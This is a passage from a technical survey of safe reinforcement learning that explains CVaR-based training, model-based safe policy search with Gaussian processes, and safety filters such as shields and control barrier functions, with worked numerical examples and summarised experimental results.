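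Suppose two policies fly ten episodes each. At the 20% level, VaR and CVaR depend only on each policy's two lowest returns. VaR is the higher of those two returns, and CVaR is their average.

| Policy | Returns, from worst to best | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 58, 60, 61, 62, 62, 63, 63, 64, 65, 66 | 62.4 | 60 | 59 |
| Bold | −100, 60, 82, 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90 | 65.1 | 60 | −20 |

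The bold policy has the better mean despite its crash, and both policies have the same VaR. The steady policy is better only on CVaR. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the boundary are. They still consider it useful where failure is a single well-defined event, such as a collision, because then the probability of failure is what matters.

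The level $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome, which for costs is the highest. A policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of 100 at the 1% level, but only 20 at the 5% level and 10 at the 10% level. If $\alpha$ is far above the probability of the disaster, CVaR therefore averages the disaster with many ordinary episodes.

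### Learning from the worst episodes

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to adjust a policy's weights to raise its CVaR. The agent runs $N$ episodes, finds the return $q$ that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$, and discards every episode above it. The remaining episodes give the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le q} (R_i - q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

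This is the ordinary policy gradient, except that it uses only bad episodes and subtracts $q$. The subtraction is necessary because changing the weights also moves the boundary between bad episodes and the rest, and the fraction below the boundary must stay at $\alpha$. The designer may subtract any constant in the ordinary policy gradient, but leaving out $q$ here can make the error in the gradient arbitrarily large.

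For the bold policy in the table, $q$ is 60, so the crash has a weight of −160 and the second-worst episode has a weight of 0. Weights are never positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces good actions.

Chow and colleagues used CVaR as a constraint instead, maximising performance while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a limit. Their algorithm adjusts its estimate of the VaR fastest, the policy's weights more slowly and a Lagrange multiplier slowest. They proved that it converges to a locally optimal policy. In their step-by-step versions, the policy also receives the cost so far as an input, because an unsafe step that is harmless early in an episode, before any cost has built up, may be disastrous once the episode has used up its allowed cost.

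Ignoring good episodes discards most of the data. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris policy at the 5% level with 1,000 games per update, which left 50 games to learn from. The policy scored lower on average but did better in its worst games. It avoided building deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points when a suitable piece arrives but raise the stack until then. In a second experiment, at the 1% level with 200 games, each update depended on two games. Sampling bad games more often, and correcting for the changed odds, more than doubled the speed of convergence.

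Other methods estimate the extremes from more of the data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean and variance. If the cost averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the probability that it reaches 25 is at most 10%. Every episode contributes to this bound, but the true probability may be far lower. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used extreme value theory, which fits a standard curve to the outcomes beyond a threshold and extrapolates from it. They trained networks to hedge financial losses. In normal markets, these behaved much like networks trained on the plain CVaR estimate, but they lost less in extreme scenarios.

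### Blindness to success

More data would not solve every problem with this gradient. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent can use the right strategy in half its episodes and still never learn it, a problem they call "blindness to success".

One example is a maze with a short route and a long one. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short route has a 20% chance of a guard, who takes away a random number of points, 32 on average. The short route has the better average return, but the long one has the better CVaR at the 5% level.

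An agent trained with the CVaR gradient took the long route in up to half of the 400 episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 20, the only ones used to compute the gradient. In most updates, the worst 20 were all episodes in which the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points. Since they all had the same return, $R_i - q$ was zero for each of them, and so the gradient was zero.

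A larger batch makes the agent less likely to get a useful gradient. Suppose a quarter of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and the agent learns from the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the chance of getting even one useful gradient in a million updates is then below one in ten million.

The method combines two remedies. The first starts training at $\alpha = 1$, where every episode counts, and lowers $\alpha$ to its target over the first 80% of the updates. The second samples hard conditions more often and weights the episodes to restore the original odds. For example, if the simulator raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 60%, each episode with a guard gets a weight of one third and each episode without one gets a weight of 2. The algorithm keeps shifting the sampling towards conditions in which the current policy does badly.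 It also draws a fifth of the episodes with the original odds, in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy improves.

In the maze, neither remedy was enough alone. With only the mild start, the agent learned from successful episodes but chose the short route, which is better on average. With only harder sampling, it still did not learn from successful episodes. With both, it learned the long route. Harder sampling requires control over the training conditions, which usually means a simulator, and it deliberately makes training more dangerous.

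*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode without changing the conditions. It counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap, then maximises the average. With a cap of 60, the steady policy in the earlier table scores 59.8 and the bold one 44. The paper proves that maximising this capped average leads to the policy with the best CVaR if the cap equals that policy's VaR. Nobody knows that value in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the current policy's VaR.

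### Estimating the whole range of costs

A critic is a network that estimates future return or cost from a state and action. An ordinary cost critic estimates the average, while a distributional one estimates a set of quantiles, such as the cost the agent will exceed in half of cases and the cost it will exceed in a tenth. To learn the second, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate. Averaging the highest quantiles gives a conditional value at risk (CVaR) for each action, so the policy can avoid a risky action in one state without becoming overly cautious everywhere. The critic learns from every step of every episode, and nobody has to interpret its weights. But its estimates of extreme costs still depend on the few extreme episodes in its data.

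Moghimi and Ávila Pires used distributional critics in an algorithm called utility-constrained policies (UCP). It ignores cost up to a budget $b$ and penalises only the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - b,\, 0)\right] \le 0$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of an episode. As written, the constraint allows no episode to exceed the budget, but the algorithm allows a small tolerance. The policy also receives the running total of cost, minus the budget, which indicates how much more cost the episode can incur. During training, the budget varies at random between 0 and 30, so an operator can choose a different budget later without retraining.

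The table shows results on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car has to reach goals, with a budget of 25. Each row covers 5,000 test episodes from five training runs.

| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained on one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| UCP with a limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
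| The same, on one budget and without the running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Penalising the excess instead of the average reduced the share of episodes over budget by about three quarters and lowered return by 2%. Return was 9% lower than with the simplest version, in the last row.

UCP had higher returns than seven existing methods on all sixteen navigation tasks. On this task, the best of the seven reached 22.3. Most of UCP's lead cannot come from the new constraint, because the simplest version, which lacks the constraint, has the highest return in the table. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point instead to the distributional critics and other standard training improvements.

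The penalty also targets the size of an excess more than its frequency. On a running task with a four-legged robot, UCP went over budget in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 25.7% for the simplest version, but those episodes had an average cost of 27.6, compared with 42.3. This trade-off is worthwhile if the cost counts steps above a speed limit, but not if any excess wrecks the machine.

### When pessimism hurts

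A pessimistic agent may take unnecessary precautions. Greenberg and colleagues trained agents to assign servers to user requests, which occasionally surge. The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient ran eight servers at all times, while the one trained with both remedies ran five and added more during a surge. In a driving task, the plain CVaR agent stayed so far behind the car it was supposed to follow that its CVaR was worse than that of an agent trained on the average. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable part, because an agent may need to be cautious in only some states.

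The extreme case is a policy that refuses to act. Mead and colleagues used a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average gain, but the player ends with nothing in 74% of games. Never betting does better in the worst fifth of games, with a gain of 0. Staking one token each time does better still, with an average gain of about 0.8 in the worst fifth and 3.6 overall.

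An agent that has learned never to bet may not discover this, because all its games end in a tie and the CVaR gradient is zero. Mead and colleagues therefore keep their cap slightly above the result of doing nothing, so that small wins still count.

There is a greater risk that the agent will refuse to do the task when the designer limits the CVaR of a separate cost, because an agent that stands still may satisfy the limit. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires set the limit to 0 on a task where a car has to press buttons, UCP's return fell from 6.4 to 0.1. The car had given up the task but still wasn't completely safe, with an average cost of 2.7.

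*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the task where a point robot reaches goals, CPO's average cost was 19, within the limit, but its worst episodes averaged 139 and it had almost stopped reaching goals.

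They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on that task, including a distributional critic and a policy that receives its remaining budget as an input. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. On two of the running tasks, however, several methods, including one that penalised only average cost, kept the worst episodes within the limit and still achieved a good return.

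Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy can often be both safe and successful in the same episode. On one running task, all their policy's episodes were safe and had high returns. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of episodes were safe, and only some of those had a high return. They present this as an association because every controllable task involved running and every uncontrollable one involved navigation.

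UCP's results show that an agent can stay within the cost limit on a navigation task and still earn a good return. On the same point-robot task, with its budget set to 0, UCP had a return of 20.6 and an average cost of 1.9. Because cost is never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, or 19, which is within the limit of 25. The return is about four fifths of what the standard algorithms earned with far more dangerous policies. UCP trained for three million steps, compared with at most one million in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, so some of the agents that seemed to have to either act dangerously or refuse the task may not have learned enough.

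Refusing to act is also not always safe. A wheeled robot can stop among obstacles, but a helicopter will crash if it stops responding to the wind. Pessimistic training can only select the least bad of the policies it finds, and for an aircraft in flight, each of those policies has to include a way to stay in the air.

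## Trying policies in a model before running them

Methods that limit the average cost or the worst outcomes still need accidents to learn from. Model-based policy search moves most of those accidents into a simulation. The agent records some real episodes, fits a model of how the system responds to its actions, and uses the model to search for a good policy. It then runs that policy on the real system, refits the model to the new data, and repeats. A designer can make this much safer by allowing a policy to run on the real system only if the model predicts that it will stay out of the forbidden states.

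The rule fails if the model is wrong and its output doesn't show it. Policy search makes such errors more harmful because it favours policies with high predicted returns, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. A simple regression model predicts a single next state even if the agent has never been near the current one.

### A model with error bars

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every input. It bases the mean on the recorded outcomes, giving most weight to those from similar inputs. A function called a kernel measures similarity, and the usual choice is

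$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ determines how far away an observation is still informative. Suppose the model has a single observation, measured with a noise variance of 0.01, and its standard deviation without any data would be 1. At a distance $r$ from the observation, the variance is $1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}/1.01$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.10 at the observation itself, 0.80 one length scale away and 1.00 three length scales away.

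Like PI-SRL's distance check, the model treats states far from the data as unknown, but its uncertainty rises gradually with distance. It can also fit a separate length scale to each state variable, so a metre of drift and a unit of tilt need not count equally. The policy can still be a neural network, because the model stores the states the agent has visited separately from the policy.

In 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen built a policy search method called PILCO around such a model. PILCO predicts a whole episode under a given policy and calculates exactly how the predicted return changes with each of the policy's parameters. Ordinary policy gradient methods estimate this from sampled episodes, so PILCO needs far fewer real trials.

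### From a predicted episode to a decision

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) adds a safety check to PILCO. The agent collects some data and trains a Gaussian process to predict how the state changes from one step to the next. It then uses this model to predict the state after one step of a candidate policy as a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$. The second prediction is harder because its starting point is already uncertain, and the resulting distribution has no usable exact formula. The method therefore calculates that distribution's mean and covariance and treats it as normal too. Repeating this gives a normal distribution for every step of the episode.

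The probability that the state at step $t$ is in the safe set $S$ is the part of the distribution that lies inside $S$. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate for the whole episode:

$$Q(\theta) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} \int_S \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,dx$$

For example, suppose a room must stay below 20.5°C for three steps. The model predicts means of 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The limit is 4, 2 and 1 standard deviations above the mean, so the probabilities of staying below it are 0.99997, 0.977 and 0.841. Their product is 0.82, so the agent may not run this policy if the threshold is 0.9. If more data reduced all three standard deviations to 0.10, the product would rise to 0.98 and the agent could run the policy, even though the predicted means had not changed.

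The search maximises $J(\theta) = R(\theta) + \xi\, Q(\theta)$, where $R$ is the predicted return and $\xi$ is the weight on the safety term $Q$. A policy with a high enough return can maximise this sum and still be dangerous, so the agent checks $Q$ separately before every real trial. If $Q$ is below the threshold, the agent raises $\xi$ and resumes the search. If $Q$ is well above the threshold, it runs the policy and lowers $\xi$ for the next round.

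Sometimes no policy passes. In one run, the agent proposed 20 policies in a row and ran none of them. Rejecting every policy prevents collisions, but it can also end learning, because an agent that runs nothing collects no data to reduce its model's uncertainty.

The product treats the steps as independent, which can make the check too strict. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of hitting an obstacle and, if it does, stays in contact for all 48 steps of the episode. The true risk is 1%, but the product is $0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$, which implies a risk of 38%. Treating every distribution as normal can either overstate or understate the danger.

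### Collisions at a junction

The first test, which is also in the 2019 conference paper of the same title, simulates two cars approaching a junction. The agent controls one of them by accelerating or braking, and the cars must not be at the junction at the same time. The policy is a small network of 20 units. Polymenakos and colleagues compared their method with a version of PILCO that subtracts a fixed-weight penalty for danger and runs every policy it finds. Each method had 48 runs of up to 15 real trials, meaning trials in the simulator that stands in for the real cars.

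| Method | Collisions | Share of trials | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adjustable weight | 30 in 526 trials | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 614 in 720 trials | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 32 in 720 trials | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight of 20 | 81 in 720 trials | 11% | 9.96 |

The best fixed weight had a slightly lower collision rate than the safety check, but a designer would have to find that weight first. Choosing a large one does not work, since a weight of 20 led to more collisions than a weight of 10. In a further experiment that isolated the effect of the check, PILCO with a starting weight of 5 and no check had 36 collisions in 240 trials. A version that started at the same weight, but checked each policy and raised the weight when necessary, had none in 138. The checked version's performance loss was nearly twice as large, at 14.45 compared with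 7.54.

The extended paper adds two tasks. In the first, two rooms share one air supply, and the agent has to warm one room from 15°C to 20°C without letting the other exceed 20.5°C. Plain PILCO broke the limit in an average of 4.5 out of 5 episodes. The version with the check never broke it in ten runs, and its temperature error was almost the same (0.95 degrees against 0.94). The second task was to control a swimming robot with eight state variables and a limit on how far its joints could bend. The checked policies broke this limit in one episode out of ten, the most that a threshold of 0.9 allows.

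A threshold of 0.9 is too low for a machine that a single error can wreck. If each of 15 policies barely passes the check, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. The count for the swimming robot also leaves out the ten episodes of random actions that supplied the model's first data. Those episodes couldn't be checked beforehand because there was no model yet.

The predicted probabilities hold only while the system behaves as it did when the agent collected its data. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, trained a similar method on a simulated pendulum, then added sensor noise and changed the pendulum's physical properties. The median number of constraint violations rose from 8 with no disturbance to 25 with the largest one. They also set a minimum on the noise level the model could infer,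 to make it more cautious. With a minimum of 0.1, results varied much less between runs, but the median under the largest disturbance was still 24.

### A cautious simulator for a rescue rover

A designer who does not trust a learned model can build a pessimistic one by hand. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, by Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, does this for a tracked search-and-rescue rover that had to climb over a wooden pallet. The policy used six parameters to control the front and rear flippers based on the rover's pitch and the height of the ground ahead. The simulator marked a run as unsafe if the rover toppled, landed too hard or struck something with a delicate part, such as a sensor. Where an important physical property was uncertain, the simulator was meant to try several values and return the worst result.

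The search keeps a probability distribution over the six parameters. In each round, it draws about 150 settings, simulates them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\omega) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\omega)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(\omega) + \gamma\, S(\omega)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $S$ is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The Lagrange multiplier $\gamma$ is supposed to keep the share of unsafe settings below a limit, usually 20%, and $\eta$ controls how far the distribution may move in one round.

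In the simulator, the average share of safe runs was usually below the 80% target. Pecka and colleagues explain that the safe settings formed a complicated region, which a normal distribution represents badly. As a further protection for the real rover, the researchers simulated each setting individually and ran only those that passed. The policy from the simulator had a reward of 0.80 in simulation but 0.73 on the real pallet. After two rounds of ten real runs each, the reward was 0.85.

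Pecka and colleagues report that learning on the real rover was safe, but twenty runs without an accident are still compatible with an accident rate of up to about 14%. The simulator's design is a stronger argument for safety, though it relies on the assumption that the simulator never labels a dangerous policy safe. That assumption depends on hand-made estimates of weight, friction and other properties.

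### Searching over a few settings

Safe Bayesian optimisation also uses a Gaussian process, but it models the policy's results instead of the machine. The input is a setting of the policy's parameters, and the output is how well, or how safely, the machine performed in a whole trial. An algorithm called SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe. It tries a new setting $\theta$ only if the lower end of the predicted range is above a safety threshold $h$:

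$$\mu(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta) \ge h$$

Each successful trial reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, so the set of permitted settings grows outwards from the first one. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use the method on a real robot, tuning a quadrotor's controller in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once.

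The factor $\beta$ determines how far the search may go. Suppose a policy has one parameter, and the first setting tried scores 2 above the threshold, measured without noise. Scores are in units of the model's standard deviation before any data. If the model's average prediction without data equals the threshold, the search may move up to 1.27 length scales from that first setting with $\beta = 1$, 0.83 with $\beta = 2$ and 0.47 with $\beta = 4$. If the correct value is 4 and the designer chooses 1, the search may try settings almost three times as far away as the data justify.

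In SafeOpt's safety theorem, $\beta$ is calculated from an upper bound $B$ on a quantity called the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they reasonably know about a real machine. Too low a bound can easily cause safety violations, while a very high one can leave the search stuck at its starting point. Many implementations use a convenient $\beta$ instead and, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), lose the theoretical guarantee altogether.

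Newer algorithms such as *PACSBO* (2024) estimate the bound during the search, so the designer no longer has to know it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that a search with an estimated bound is safe with high probability. Such a proof still needs some assumption about how the function behaves between the settings the agent has tried, because a finite number of trials cannot rule out a narrow drop between two of them.

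The method does not extend directly to policies with many weights. The small helicopter network described earlier has 320. If the search may move 0.83 length scales in total and changes all the weights equally, each weight can move by only 0.046 length scales. Trying each weight separately in both directions would take 640 flights and would test only policies close to the first one. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of similarity in behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change what it does, but the Gaussian process would treat the reordered network as a distant, unknown setting. A model of the machine avoids these problems because its inputs are states and actions, whose number does not grow with the size of the policy.

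### Neural networks and a safe starting policy

Two methods from 2026 combine a model of the machine with large policy networks. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a baseline policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps track of the cost during each real episode. It lets the new policy take an action $a_t$ only if

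$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\hat{Q}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then follows the baseline. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 12. If the estimate of the remaining discounted cost is 9, the action goes ahead. If it is 14, the baseline takes over. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

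The new policy trains inside the model, where it can do dangerous things without causing harm. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over in reality, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the baseline would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing over whenever it can do better than the baseline within the limit. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

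Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy SOOPER runs during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also bounded the total return lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy. If the system is regular enough, this loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The proofs assume random disturbances of a known kind, a known bound $B$ on how irregular the system's behaviour is, and a baseline that is safe under every model compatible with the initial knowledge.

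The theorem also specifies how large the penalty for uncertainty must be:

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances, and $\bar{C}$ is an upper bound on the cost of a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, twelve state variables, $\bar{C} = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is about 8,800 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add about 880 to the estimated discounted cost, although the true cost could never exceed 100. An agent with that penalty would almost never leave the baseline. Wendl and colleagues treated the penalty as an adjustable setting in their experiments and measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Their results are therefore evidence for a practical version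 of SOOPER that the theorem does not strictly cover.

The experimental evidence for SOOPER is good. On five simulated tasks where the physics differed from the baseline's training, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. It also stayed within the limit on a task where the policy saw only camera images, and when every action had a random error of up to an eighth of the full range. Another test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. Averaged over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward and met the cost limit throughout training.

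### Thirty possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces SOOPER's penalty with a direct test. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ possible versions of the system from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every version. As data come in, SBSRL corrects any version that has become implausible. It also requires each policy to visit states where the model is uncertain, and stops exploring when no safe policy can provide enough new information.

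With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real system, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. The proof requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that no version is close enough, and $\phi$ increases as the required match becomes closer. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 versions. A helicopter with twelve would need more than $10^{26}$.

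Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their experiments with Gaussian processes and 5 neural networks in the larger ones. They describe the bound as a worst case and say that the theorems do not carry over to the neural-network version. The second theorem, on return, guarantees a result close to the best only among policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. The agent may not find a safe way of driving that differs sharply from the baseline if every intermediate style would crash.

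On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the researchers compared three ways of drawing the versions.

| Way of drawing versions | Pendulum, return | Cart and pole, return | Largest violation, cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before any data | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Afresh after each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Afresh at each step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

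No method broke the limit on the pendulum task. The violation of 0.025 is an average over five runs, and its spread is consistent with only one run exceeding the limit, by about 0.13. The third method had the best return on the pendulum, and the researchers used it in their main experiments, although their proof does not cover it. When they ignored the model's uncertainty and tested policies only against its average prediction, the agent broke its limit on both tasks.

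The neural-network version stayed within its limits on five larger simulated tasks and earned more reward than SOOPER from the same starting data. On a race car, it improved on its starting policy over three runs of 75 episodes without exceeding its cost limit. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a related method, Dyna-SAuR, which uses an uncertain neural model to train a separate component that blocks risky actions. Dyna-SAuR also lacks a rigorous guarantee.

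### What the designer has to supply

Both 2026 methods depend on safe behaviour established beforehand. For the race car, Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 steps of driving with a safe but mediocre policy. If the starting policy is dangerous in some situation, the model may predict the danger only after the agent has been in that situation. SOOPER's baseline must also be able to recover from any state in which it takes over.

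The limit applies only to the expected total cost. Vignola and colleagues set the race car's limit high enough to allow light contact with the tyres. Both teams list safety in each state as future work.

Even with a perfect model, a safety check covers only the hazards that the designer has defined. SOOPER's race car had a cost for hitting the tyres, which rose with its speed, and a cost for leaving the test area, but neither would have covered hitting a person who stepped into that area. The swimming robot's hazard was easy to leave out because the standard version of the task has no safety limits. Without them, the robot often learned to bend its first joint with full force, which gave it a burst of speed and then left it stuck with the motors still pushing. An accurate model would have predicted this, but the safety check would have let the policy run until someone added a limit on the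 joint angles.

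## Guards outside the policy network

SOOPER's rule for handing control to its baseline is one kind of safety filter, a component outside the policy that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. A filter takes the current state and the policy's proposed action, and returns the action the agent carries out. Its designer has to know what an action will do, but not why the policy chose it, so the policy can be a network that nobody understands, or even a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a filter on a modified F-16 jet, which blended a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits.

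### The last moment to brake

A car heading straight for a wall is a simple example of what a filter has to work out. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, the car can still stop in time only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 metres per second, with $b = 5$ metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the filter applies full braking only when the wall is 2 metres away, the car will hit the wall at 8.9 metres per second.

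A filter that makes ten decisions a second also has to look one step ahead. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration $a$ for the next $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. The filter can allow it if the car could still stop afterwards:

$$d - v\,\Delta t - \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2 \ge \frac{(v + a\,\Delta t)^2}{2b}$$

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car will travel 1.01 metres during the step and then need 10.40 metres to stop. The filter must therefore block that action when less than 11.41 metres remain. It can let the car coast at 11 metres, but at 10 metres it must apply full braking.

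The states from which the car can still stop form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that in each state some action keeps the car inside the set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest such set. One line of arithmetic defines that set for the car, but nobody can write it down for a walking robot, so designers approximate it.

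### Four ways to build a filter

The main designs differ in what they must know about the world.

| Design | What it must know | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | How each action changes the safety measurements over one step | The nearest action predicted to respect the limits |
| Shield | Written rules and a coarse model of everything the environment can do | A list of permitted actions, or a substitute for a forbidden one |
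| Control barrier function | The equations of motion and a function that measures the safety margin | The nearest action that uses up the margin slowly enough |
| Safety critic | Examples of past failures | The proposed action, or one with a lower estimated risk |

**Projection.** Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that a safety measurement $c$, such as the temperature in a data centre, changes in proportion to the action over one step. A small network, trained on logged steps, supplies the coefficients $g(s)$. If the policy proposes $a_\pi$ and the limit is $C$, the filter returns

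$$a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a_\pi - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

For example, suppose the temperature is 24.5°C, the limit is 25°C and the coefficients are (0.6, −0.8). A proposed action of (1, −0.5) would bring the temperature to 25.5°C. The filter changes the action to (0.7, −0.1), which brings the temperature to exactly 25°C. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

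Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay between walls. They counted no violations in the evaluation episodes of ten training runs per task. That count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they had used earlier to fit the filter's coefficients. Those episodes ended whenever the agent hit a limit.

Predicting one step ahead is also not enough for a machine with momentum, so the researchers moved the limits inwards to leave room for evasive action. The car would need a margin of 10 metres at 10 metres per second, and the filter would then enforce that margin even at walking pace.

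**Shields.** Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science for proving systems correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one from a finite-state model of the environment and rules in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or never happen. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, even if the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

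One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and its size does not depend on the policy.

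**Control barrier functions.** A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The closer the agent gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and $h$ never becomes negative. If $h$ is simply the car's distance to the wall, the condition limits its speed to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the car has to start braking at 20 metres instead of 10. With $\alpha = 1$ it may still be going at 10 metres per second when the wall is 10 metres away, but keeping to the limit from there would take twice the deceleration that the brakes can produce.

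Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin faced the same problem in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), which deals with teams of robots controlled by acceleration. When a robot is coasting towards an obstacle, no available acceleration may meet the condition, so their filter allows a violation but keeps it as small as possible. Chen, Mestres and colleagues warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) that barrier filters can also disrupt the task, because a filtered system may circle endlessly or settle at a point that is not its goal.

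**Safety critics.** A safety critic is a network that estimates the danger of an action from experience, without equations or a formal model. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained one to estimate

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_{\text{risk}}^t\, c_t\right]$$

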